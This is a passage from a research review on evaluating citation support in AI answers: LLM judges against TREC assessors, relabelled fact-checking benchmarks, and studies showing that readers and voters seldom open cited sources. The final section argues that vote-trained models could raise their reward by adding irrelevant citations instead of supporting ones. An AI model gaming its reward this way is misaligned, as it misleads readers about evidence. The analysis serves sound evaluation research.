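| What the sentence says | What the passage says | Assessor | GPT-4o | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. | Mentions Kennedy; the part quoted does not mention Styles | Full | None | GPT-4o right |
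| Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate, as both were 19. | Says exactly this | None | Full | GPT-4o right |
| Swift's relationship with the younger Taylor Lautner was controversial because of the age difference. | Gives both ages and disapproves | Full | Partial | Assessor right |
| Some partners reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety. | Reports that Swift felt this about one partner, John Mayer | Full | Partial | Assessor right |

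The first two rows show the mistakes that Thakur and colleagues attribute to people. Assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked "no support", as with Joe Jonas. Other times, they marked "full support" when the passage said nothing relevant. Thakur and colleagues suspect the assessors were relying on what they already knew, which would be easy with a celebrity's well-publicised relationships.

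The rulings in the last two rows are harder to accept. The sentence about naivety refers to "some partners", but the passage names only one, and a strict reader could well call that partial support. The word "controversial" is also an inference, drawn from the passage's tone. If these are typical of GPT-4o's mistakes, some of them are really disagreements about how strict to be, like those between the raters and experts in Rashkin and colleagues' study.

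Thakur and colleagues also describe clearer errors. GPT-4o confused terms with similar meanings, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and chose "full support" when the passage supported only the beginning. It also chose "partial support" for passages that were on the sentence's topic but supported none of its content. Consistent with this last error, assessors working from scratch chose "none" for 42% of the citations that GPT-4o called partial. They chose "full" for another 25%.

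But "partial support" was sometimes the better answer. One sentence says that Swift became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. The cited passage quotes someone saying that she is "way less naive", but doesn't mention her choices there. The assessor chose "no support", but GPT-4o's choice of "partial support" seems right.

Both judges marked a citation as full support for a sentence saying that Swift's relationship with Mayer inspired her song "Dear John". The cited passage says that she wrote the song about the break-up, but adds that she refuses to confirm that it is about him. A careful reader might want the answer to mention her refusal. The re-examination left this citation out because it sampled only disagreements between the judges.

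### Good rankings from unreliable judgments

GPT-4o and the assessors often disagreed about single citations, yet they ranked the 45 systems in nearly the same order. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The 45 systems form 990 pairs, and a tau of 0.88 means that about 94% of those pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

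| What is ranked | From scratch: precision | From scratch: recall | Label shown: precision | Label shown: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, averaged over topics | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Per-topic averages | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Each system on each topic | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Rankings hold up well because averaging removes much of the error. On the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o scored a citation 0.11 points higher than the assessor did on average, with a standard deviation of 0.39. If GPT-4o adds the same 0.11 to every system's average, the order does not change. The rest of the error shrinks as more judgments are averaged. Each system had about 150 judged citations, so if the errors were independent, the error in its average would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 (0.39/√150). Errors on the same topic are probably correlated, which makes the true variation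 larger, but the systems' scores ranged from below 0.2 to 0.79. Even a judge that is poor at scoring single citations can rank systems whose scores differ that much.

The averages are less useful for comparing systems with similar scores. The assessors scored five systems between 0.64 and 0.67, and GPT-4o put them in a different order. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) discusses a concern from research on relevance that LLM judges agree with people less on the best systems. It does not cover support, and the problem is not obvious here, since the assessors' top five were all in GPT-4o's top six.

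Showing the labels raised agreement on single citations, but agreement on the ranking of systems was lower (0.79 compared with 0.88 for precision). One likely reason is that the condition with labels shown had only 14 topics and about 93 judgments per system, so each system's score was averaged over less data.

Missing data also affected the rankings. One system ranked 19th of 45 under GPT-4o and last under the assessors. In the tables for the from-scratch topics, its answers average 14.1 sentences under GPT-4o but only 1.7 under the assessors, which suggests that the assessors never judged most of its answers and that the missing judgments counted as zeros. This system accounts for 26 of the roughly 57 pairs of systems that the two rankings put in a different order, so GPT-4o's ranking probably matched the assessors' judgments even more closely than the reported figure indicates.

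On the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o disagreed with the trained assessor on 44% of citations. An LLM judge like this could still help a company choose between two search systems, because that comparison averages over many citations. Averaging doesn't help a reader deciding whether to trust one citation, so the same judge could be a poor basis for marking individual citations as "verified".

### The 2025 tracks

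The ranking argument depends on an LLM judge being about equally lenient towards every system. Results from the following year give reason to doubt this. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared NIST's assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. As in 2024, the judges used the same three labels and looked only at first citations. They covered 17 topics written as longer requests.

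The two rankings were again similar, and Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable substitute for people when comparing systems. But the model was more lenient than the assessors, and much more so for some systems than for others. It gave one system a weighted precision of 0.82, compared with 0.78 from the assessors, and another 0.80, compared with 0.49. The second system ranked 17th on weighted recall under the assessors' judgments and 6th under the model's, so a research group that relied on the model would have misjudged how its system compared with others.

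A system could score high on support without giving good answers. The system with the assessors' best support score (0.84) ranked last of 20 for how much of the essential information its answers contained. The system that ranked first on information scored only 0.36 on support. Bing Chat showed a similar trade-off in the 2023 audit.

A separate TREC track, RAGTIME, had systems write reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) counted a sentence as supported only if each of its citations fully supported it alone. They compared the assessors' scores with those of Auto-ARGUE, an automatic method that used a Llama 3 model. The two rankings of systems on sentence support had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, lower than in the 2024 study. The scores were also far apart, with one system scoring 0.96 with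 Auto-ARGUE and 0.56 with the assessors.

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. Auto-ARGUE's scores could support that, since several systems scored above 0.9, but the best system reached only 0.64 in the human scores.

Because of an error in assigning the work, assessors judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and documents behind the human scores, and Lawrie and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to judge the rest. GPT-5 Mini was strict, and the resulting scores closely tracked those they would have got by marking every missing pair as unsupported. Some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.56 may therefore come from comparing a lenient LLM judge with a strict one. GPT-5 Mini had a precision and recall of about 0.81 against the assessors' labels on 1,000 pairs. The organisers found similar agreement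 when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work themselves.

### Auto-Judge

A comparison between one LLM judge and one group of assessors goes out of date when new models appear. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared test for LLM judges that researchers can repeat each year. The test runs different LLM judges on topics and cited answers from several TREC tracks and compares the results with the tracks' official scores. The pilot data come from the RAG track, RAGTIME and DRAGUN, a track on assessing the credibility of news.

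Auto-Judge is designed to address problems that the 2024 study could not rule out. An LLM judge may rate text from a model like itself more favourably, and GPT-4o judged several systems that used GPT-4o to write their answers. A system may also score highly mostly because it works like its judge. The human labels may also have been in a model's training data, so Auto-Judge runs the judges and finishes the evaluation before releasing the labels. The organisers can also alter the cited documents to test whether misleading text causes a judge to make mistakes.

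Auto-Judge has so far produced little evidence on how well LLM judges match people on support. In its first experiment on citations, Llama 3.1 checked whether documents supported the sentences citing them in RAGTIME reports. The experiment compared these verdicts with the official scores from Auto-ARGUE, which used the same prompt with a later Llama model. Even these two closely related judges ranked the systems quite differently, with a tau of 0.47, which means they put about 73% of pairs in the same order. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model version and the way the scores were combined.

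## Benchmark labels that were checked a second time

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts against the judge. At TREC, a second person who reviewed disputed citations agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the trained assessor. Other research groups have rechecked the labels of older benchmarks to find out how many were wrong, how many nobody could decide, and why.

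### SAFE against the FActScore labels

Min and colleagues' FActScore came with human labels for facts in AI-written biographies. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), they chose 183 subjects from Wikipedia, had three language models write the biographies, and used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to split each biography into single facts. Human raters corrected the list of facts, set aside irrelevant ones, and marked whether English Wikipedia supported the rest.

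*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used about 16,000 of these facts to test SAFE, a checker that has a language model search Google and decide from the results whether a fact is supported. SAFE gave the same label as the raters 72% of the time. The researchers then judged 100 randomly chosen disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76, the raters right in 19, and neither right in five. If those 100 cases are typical, and SAFE and the raters were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters about 77%.

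But the raters checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. Suppose a biography says that a footballer once coached a school team, and a local newspaper confirms this but Wikipedia doesn't mention it. A rater who marks the claim as unsupported is correct about Wikipedia, and SAFE is also correct if it finds the newspaper and marks the claim as supported. The researchers settled the 100 disagreements with Google Search, so they would have counted this rater as wrong. Their result shows that the labels are a poor guide to what the web supports, but not how often the raters misread Wikipedia.

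A later result suggests the difference in evidence may not matter much. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search in SAFE with a search of Wikipedia and compared the scores. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. However, the versions could have similar totals and still disagree on individual facts, and the correlation would stay high even if the Wikipedia version always rejected a few more. The test also used questions about 38 general topics instead of biographies.

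### Screening 14 benchmarks

Rechecking every label in a benchmark is expensive, so Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used language models to pick out the suspicious ones. They drew on 14 benchmarks that pair statements with documents, and went through four steps:

1. A language model read each statement without its document and discarded those it considered too vague to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the statements. The researchers dropped another 3% that nearly copied the document, and balanced the rest so that half had the label "supported". That left 1,749.
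2. Four language models judged whether the document supported each statement. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases.
3. Three LLM judges read the dissenting model's reasoning and looked for gaps and logical errors. The researchers kept a case only if all three judges approved, which left 344.
4. Two of the researchers examined each remaining case, for about four minutes on average. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

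Seo and colleagues called a label wrong only if both researchers accepted the model's reasoning and neither saw anything debatable. By this rule, 117 labels (6.7% of the 1,749) were wrong and 159 cases (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases, the model had made a mistake. The researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 cases and had to go through many of them again.

The combined figure of 16% could be too low, because nobody looked at labels that all four models accepted, and any mistake the raters shared with the models stayed in. It could also be too high, because the researchers read the model's reasoning before giving their own verdict, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help, though not to trust it fully. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed how strongly a model's suggestion can sway people, so some of the 117 labels may have been defensible.

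Seo and colleagues also warn that the 16% does not apply to the full benchmarks, since they had already removed the vaguest statements. One of the 14 benchmarks, ClaimVerify, comes from the 2023 audit of AI search engines. In a random sample of 100 of its statements, the first filter discarded 59. The audit's raters may still have had enough context to judge those statements, because they had read the question and the whole answer, which the filter was not given. Of the 100 ClaimVerify cases that reached the later steps, eight were ambiguous. The number labelled "not supported" fell from 50 to 35 and the number labelled "supported" rose from 50 to 57, so in this set the raters had more often been too strict than too lenient.

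### How the rankings changed

Seo and colleagues then scored nine automatic checkers, first on the original labels and then on a version with the wrong labels corrected and the ambiguous cases removed. The score is macro F1, the average of a checker's F1 on "supported" and its F1 on "not supported". These are the five that did best on the original labels, all of them models from 2024 and early 2025:

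| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically to check whether a source supports a claim, and the others are much larger general models. A developer could have concluded from the original labels that MiniCheck was as good as o1.

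Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found a larger shift. They took 160 cases from each of four datasets and had two of their own researchers judge those where a group of language models disagreed with the label. The two researchers saw neither the label nor the models' verdict, so they couldn't be influenced by either. Depending on the dataset, 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. After the labels were corrected, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, and DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth.

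Both studies probably exaggerate how much the large models improved. They rechecked only the labels that language models had disputed, and correcting those labels is very unlikely to lower the score of a similar model. If MiniCheck disputed a wrong label that the four screening models accepted, nobody rechecked it and MiniCheck still lost the point. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of their ranking for this reason, but they included o1, which comes from the same company as two of them. A fairer test would also recheck a random sample of the labels that no model disputed.

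The same selection helps explain why language models scored so low on the 159 ambiguous cases, since a case could enter this set only if a language model had disagreed with its original label. Measured against those labels, o1 scored only 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, while random guessing would score roughly 50. Seo and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suspect that the benchmarks labelled unclear cases in different ways.

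A language model can also disagree with a correct label. In the dataset where Nahum and colleagues' models disagreed with the most labels (39%), the two researchers found only 17% of the labels wrong.

### Raters who had seen more than the model

Li and colleagues studied 321 disagreements between GPT-3.5 and the human labels in AttributionBench. They attributed about two thirds to the model overlooking or misreading details. They traced 26.8% to raters having seen more than the model, which includes 15.6% where the stored text was ambiguous or incomplete and 11.2% where the label itself seemed not to fit.

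The raters went through each answer one claim at a time, so they could use what they had learned from earlier claims as well as the full web pages. Li and colleagues tried also giving GPT-3.5 the question and the full answer, but this did not help. The model started rejecting claims for not answering the question, even when the source supported them.

Li and colleagues do not conclude that a quarter of the labels are wrong, and one of their examples shows how difficult rechecking is. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the stored passage, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The raters marked the claim as supported, but GPT-3.5 rejected it, and Li and colleagues call it impossible to reach the raters' verdict from the passage. The raters' label looks better than the correction, because 2026 minus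 24 is 2002 and Rashkin and colleagues' test allows this kind of arithmetic. A strict judge could still object that the passage doesn't name the World Cup.

### Claims that made raters uncertain

Another way to find doubtful labels is to ask the raters which ones they are unsure of. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) needed labels for 560 claims from AI-written answers to questions about the news. They gave candidates a test of 42 claims and hired four of the six who completed it, at $15 to $20 an hour. For each claim, the four raters searched nine or ten articles, chose a label and quoted their evidence. They could also mark the label as uncertain, and were told they would not be penalised for it. One of the researchers also labelled every claim, with access to all 1,479 articles in the collection.

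| Claims | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All claims | 0.49 |
| No rater reported uncertainty (56% of claims) | 0.68 |
| At least one rater reported uncertainty | 0.38 |

People can therefore predict to some extent where others will disagree with them, and asking them how sure they are takes almost no effort. Metropolitansky and Larson point to a similar pattern in *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous claims paired with Wikipedia passages, where alpha was 0.55 when raters were certain and 0.21 when they were not. But an alpha of 0.68 still leaves many disagreements between raters who all felt sure, and asking raters to report uncertainty cannot catch those.

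When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements, they found that some came from mistakes and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. They used the majority label for 81% of the claims. For the other 19%, they used one researcher's label, either because there was no majority or because the hired raters had missed evidence, misapplied the instructions or lacked the right article. Those labels therefore depend on one person, who also helped develop the checker that the labels were meant to test.

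### The crowdworkers and the Hudson River

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short AI-written "highlights" of hotels for the travel site trivago. In the study, 124 crowdworkers compared highlights with the hotel's description and marked any words that the description did not support. Each worker saw ten pairs, including two attention checks with an obvious error, such as a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

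Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, despite the usual precautions. The researchers had run three pilot studies, hired only native English speakers with good approval rates, and paid those who passed a bonus of £4.60 an hour on top of the £8 base rate.

Many workers marked too many errors. When trivago's experts examined 60 of the marked errors, 32 were not errors. The problem was worse for long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail assumed it was missing, although the instructions had told them to use the search function. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the attention check, but neither matched people well at finding the subtler errors.

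The form of the task may also have contributed. In an earlier round, people only had to choose between "no errors", two kinds of error, and both kinds, and about two thirds to three quarters of the judgments came from people who passed the single attention check. Having to pass two checks instead of one probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 24%. Marking the exact words that are wrong also takes more care than choosing a category.

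### Four causes and what can cure them

These studies point to four different reasons why a label can be bad, and each responds differently to training, higher pay or extra labels.

| Cause | Example | Training | Pay | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reading | A worker overlooks the Hudson River in Dubai | Helps | Helps only if it rewards care | Help if most raters are careful |
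| Missing evidence | The article that supports a news claim is not among the ten that the rater received | Helps only with searching | Can buy more time to search | Help if one rater's find can decide |
| Vague instructions | A page says "Pickler" won a dancing contest, and the claim says "Kellie Pickler" | Helps once someone sets a rule | No | No |
| Real ambiguity | A company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim calls this an apology | No | No | Reveal it but do not resolve it |

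Training raters helps most when the problem is vague instructions. Raters in AttributionBench rejected the claim about Kellie Pickler, whereas Rashkin and colleagues' raters accepted a passage that named only "mayer" for a claim about John Mayer. Either rule works if every rater follows it. Vague instructions may also explain an example in Nahum and colleagues, where "She is the nominee in 2016" was rejected even though the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for that year. They count this label as an error, but a rater who wanted every sentence to make sense by itself might have objected to "she".

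Seo and colleagues found that the rule for accepting a statement can make a large difference, at least for language models. When the prompt told o1 to accept whatever the document strongly implied, it approved 81% of the cases with ambiguous wording. It approved 55% when the prompt included nine worked examples and told it to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document.

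Like training, discussion can help raters agree. The two researchers in Nahum and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.49 when they judged separately and 0.85 after discussing their disagreements. In discussion, people notice slips and have to agree on a rule, although one person may simply persuade the other. Training has limits, however. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their raters and gave them detailed feedback twice, and alpha was still only 0.49. Some cases need a rater who knows the subject, such as a lawyer or physician. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the source lists a phonetic symbol among the consonants of the Araona language, and the claim says that the language has the Spanish "ñ". A rater has to know the symbol to tell that they are the same sound.

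The bonus in the hotel study was not enough to produce careful work. The study had no group without a bonus, so the bonus may still have helped a little. Money can be more useful when it pays for more time. For *FEVER* (2018), an early fact-checking dataset, experts searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found only 72% of the evidence that the experts found, though 95% of the annotators' evidence was good.

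Collecting several labels per claim reduces errors from careless reading if the raters err independently and are right more often than not. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if most raters overlook the same sentence in a long article, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. When each rater has a 40% chance of finding the sentence, at least two of three will find it only 35% of the time. Extra labels also help little when the individual labels are close to noise. Nahum and colleagues collected three labels per case from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, whose agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.07).

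When evidence is hard to find, it can help to combine labels by a rule other than majority vote. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators label 1,913 Japanese claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. If one annotator found a passage that settled the claim and the other two found nothing, the label from the one who found it was used. If each annotator independently has a 40% chance of finding the passage, at least one of the three will find it 78% of the time. However, one annotator who reads too much into a passage can overrule two careful colleagues.

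Niwa and colleagues also removed some of the vagueness in advance by fixing the date for which each claim had to be true and the list of websites that counted as evidence. Two new annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. This agreement is far higher than in the other studies, but the new annotators received the passage that the first group had used. The result therefore shows that people can agree on what a given passage supports, but not that they would have found the same passage. The original labels cost about $7.50 per claim.

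Some cases have no clear answer, however much is spent on labelling them. Five raters might split three to two on whether "it was a joke, and no offense was meant" is an apology. If a benchmark stores only the majority label, a checker that agrees with the minority loses points. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest recording the raters' vote split as well as the final label. Seo and colleagues moved such cases into a separate set, so that a checker's main score depends only on cases with a clear answer.

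## Readers and voters who saw citations: whether they looked

The raters in the studies so far judged citations because researchers asked them to. Nobody asks this of people who read AI answers for their own purposes, or of most of the people whose votes between two answers help companies rank and train models. If they never open a source, a bad citation can reassure them as much as a good one.

### Trust in answers with random citations

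In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each of GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. About a third of the participants saw no citations, a third saw one per answer and a third saw five. Some citations came from a web search for the answer's text. Others came from searches for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about taxes. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over the number to see the web address.

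Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, answers with one citation 8.10 and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations scored 0.27 below relevant ones. They conclude that even random citations raise trust. Their figures suggest this, since answers with random citations come out roughly 0.13 to 0.26 points above answers with none, depending on how one combines the figures. But they did not test this difference directly across all answers. Their regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

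Participants looked at a cited page's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). About 42% of participants looked at least once, and those shown five citations were more likely to do so (59 of 101, compared with 24 of the other 96). Even these checks were shallow, because an address does not show what the page says.

People checked too few citations for checking to explain much of the 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with random citations and those with relevant ones. Nobody could tell that a citation was random without looking at its address, so each check would have had to lower trust by nearly three points to produce the whole gap. Answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap may be due to chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who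 saw relevant ones.

People had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. This is a correlation, so it can't show that checking lowered trust. Sceptical people may simply check more, as Ding and colleagues' theory predicts. People who looked at a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less.

### One invalid link among several

In a larger, preregistered experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed each of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable reference links. Participants rated each answer on five aspects of trust, on a seven-point scale.

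References raised average trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. These effects are small, but they remained statistically significant when Li and Aral tested them against random reshufflings of the groups.

To test whether people reacted to bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of three answers that each person in the reference group saw. Depending on the question, the new link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be chance. The margin of error allows a fall of up to about 0.05, roughly half of what references had added to trust. The estimate for irrelevant pages alone is too imprecise to show much, because only two questions used them.

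Li and Aral found no evidence that participants noticed the invalid links. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but an invalid link there did not significantly lower their trust in that answer or in the later ones. Li and Aral inferred this from the ratings, so some participants may have noticed a dead link and trusted the answer anyway, which would be reasonable if the other links worked and the text seemed right. The paper's abstract says that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated", but the experiment tested answers with one bad link among good ones, so it does not show how people would react if every reference were bad.

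The group shown references spent six seconds longer on each answer than the group without them, and made 0.3 more clicks of any kind per page. Few of them could have read many sources in that time.

Two of Google's original answers already had faulty references, so Li and Aral left them out of the comparison. According to one, a tetanus booster is recommended every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article gave a much wider age range. A reader would have to open the article and compare the ages to find this error, which is harder than noticing a broken link.

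### How often people open sources

Both experiments took place in March and early April 2024, when AI search was newer. In a more recent study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention references. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students were still satisfied with the answers, mostly rating them above 4 out of 5.

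Twelve students are too few to compare the systems. A student may also already know the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and can then sensibly skip the references to save time. But the students had been asked to judge accuracy, so people reading for their own purposes might check even less.

Researchers often skip checks too, although checking sources is part of their job. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses. Among the respondents, 41.5% of authors said they copy reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. About three quarters of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

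The survey relied on self-reports, and Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated how careful they are. Of the respondents, 86.7% said they verify citations, which is hard to reconcile with the share who copy entries unchecked. People who chose to answer may also differ from those who did not.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the results of such habits in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security published from 2020 to 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. One invalid reference appeared in 16 papers, probably because researchers had copied it from one another. These figures count only references that the team could not trace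 to a real work. They leave out citations of real papers that do not support the claims made, which take much longer to find.

### Votes for answers with more citations

People who skip the sources can still influence how AI systems cite. On public comparison sites, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The sites use these votes to rank the models, and developers can also train models on the votes.

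Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran such a site for models with web search from March to May 2025. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models, and 11,650 people from 136 countries used the site. To find out which features win votes, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts votes from the difference. Adding a feature such as the number of citations gives:

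P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + β × difference in the feature))

A positive β means voters favoured answers with more of the feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.21, so an answer one unit higher on the study's normalised scale should win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model split the answers into claims and judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting and irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost equally (β = 0.29 and 0.27), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that voters do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

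That conclusion depends on the LLM judge's labels. If the judge often labeled supporting pages irrelevant, or the reverse, the two groups would be mixed and their effects would look similar even if voters could tell good citations from bad. The "irrelevant" group also included claims that differed only subtly from the page's content, which other studies might label partial support. A voter who opened such a page might well accept the citation.

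The evidence from the votes is also correlational. Models that search more thoroughly may both cite more pages and write better answers, and voters may be responding to the better answers. Voters also preferred longer answers (β of 0.33), which have room for more citations of every kind. Even so, Search Arena is better evidence on whether people reward bad citations than the 2023 audit. The audit's correlation between usefulness and citation precision was based on four systems. When Miroyan and colleagues tested a search model on a general chat site, they turned off its citations to avoid biasing the votes.

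### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

An analysis of scientists' votes seems to contradict Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 votes from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions written by 23 models. It also used 169 votes from ResearchQA, a dataset that compares two models, cast by people who had PhDs or were working towards them. Voters in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

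Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their *diversity*, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four different papers once each has a diversity of 2, and one that cites the same paper four times has a diversity of 0. Citing each of the four papers twice doubles the number of citations but leaves diversity at 2.

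They then estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the other features constant, including length and how much content the other answer lacks. They also had four open-weight language models choose between the same answers without access to the sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

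| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: number | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | n.s. |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | n.s. | +8.8 | n.s. |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | n.s. | n.s. |

The researchers preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. On SciArena, all four LLM judges favoured a wider range of sources more strongly than people did. On ResearchQA, the estimated preference for a wider range was highest among people, but 169 votes are too few for a precise comparison.

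### Why the two analyses differ

The two studies may disagree largely because they counted different things. Search Arena counted cited sources. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, and found a negative effect for number when diversity stays the same, for example when an answer cites the same papers repeatedly. An answer that cites five pages instead of two would usually have both more citations and more diverse ones, which have opposite effects in their analysis. Both results could be right if voters like additional sources but dislike repeated ones.

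The studies also controlled for different things. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved papers, so an answer could not win because its model had searched better, whereas each system in Search Arena did its own search. Hou and colleagues also held length and content constant, while Search Arena's main description of its citation analysis mentions no control for length.

The voters also differed. SciArena's were researchers, who may recognise a reference or see a long string of them as padding, while Search Arena's were members of the public asking about whatever interested them.

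The format of the citations may also affect which answers people prefer. SciArena prints names and years inside the sentence, as in "(Li et al. 2025a)", and several in a row make the text hard to read. But people preferred fewer citations in ResearchQA too, where answers commonly use short bracketed numbers, so clutter can't fully explain the preference.

SciArena doesn't show that researchers penalise answers whose citations don't support them. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the answers, and researchers who had access to the sources may not have opened them. They may have judged citations by how they looked, as the public may have done in Search Arena. In ResearchQA, people did penalise answers whose citations did not match the reference list (−10.1 points), but they could find that error without opening a source.

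### How unchecked votes could reward bad citations

WebGPT's developers warned in 2021 that their training would favour references that raters find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence. Training on votes can have the same effect. If voters like irrelevant citations as much as supporting ones, their votes give a reward model no signal to distinguish between them. Finding a page that supports a claim takes a good search and careful reading, but almost any page can serve as an irrelevant citation. An AI system trained with that reward model can therefore raise its score more easily by adding citations than by improving them.

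A simple model shows how much checking it would take to prevent this. Suppose an unsupporting citation raises an answer's score by *g* when the voter doesn't check it and lowers it by *c* when the voter does. If voters check a share *p* of citations, the average effect on the score is:

(1 − p) × g − p × c

Adding the bad citation brings a net gain on average unless the penalty *c* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the reward *g*, where *p* is the share of citations that voters check. If voters check 10% of citations, about as often as Ding and colleagues' participants looked at addresses, the penalty for a bad citation would have to be more than nine times the reward for an unchecked one. If they check half, the penalty only has to be larger than the reward. This calculation assumes that everyone who checks recognises a bad citation, so the real penalty would need to be higher.

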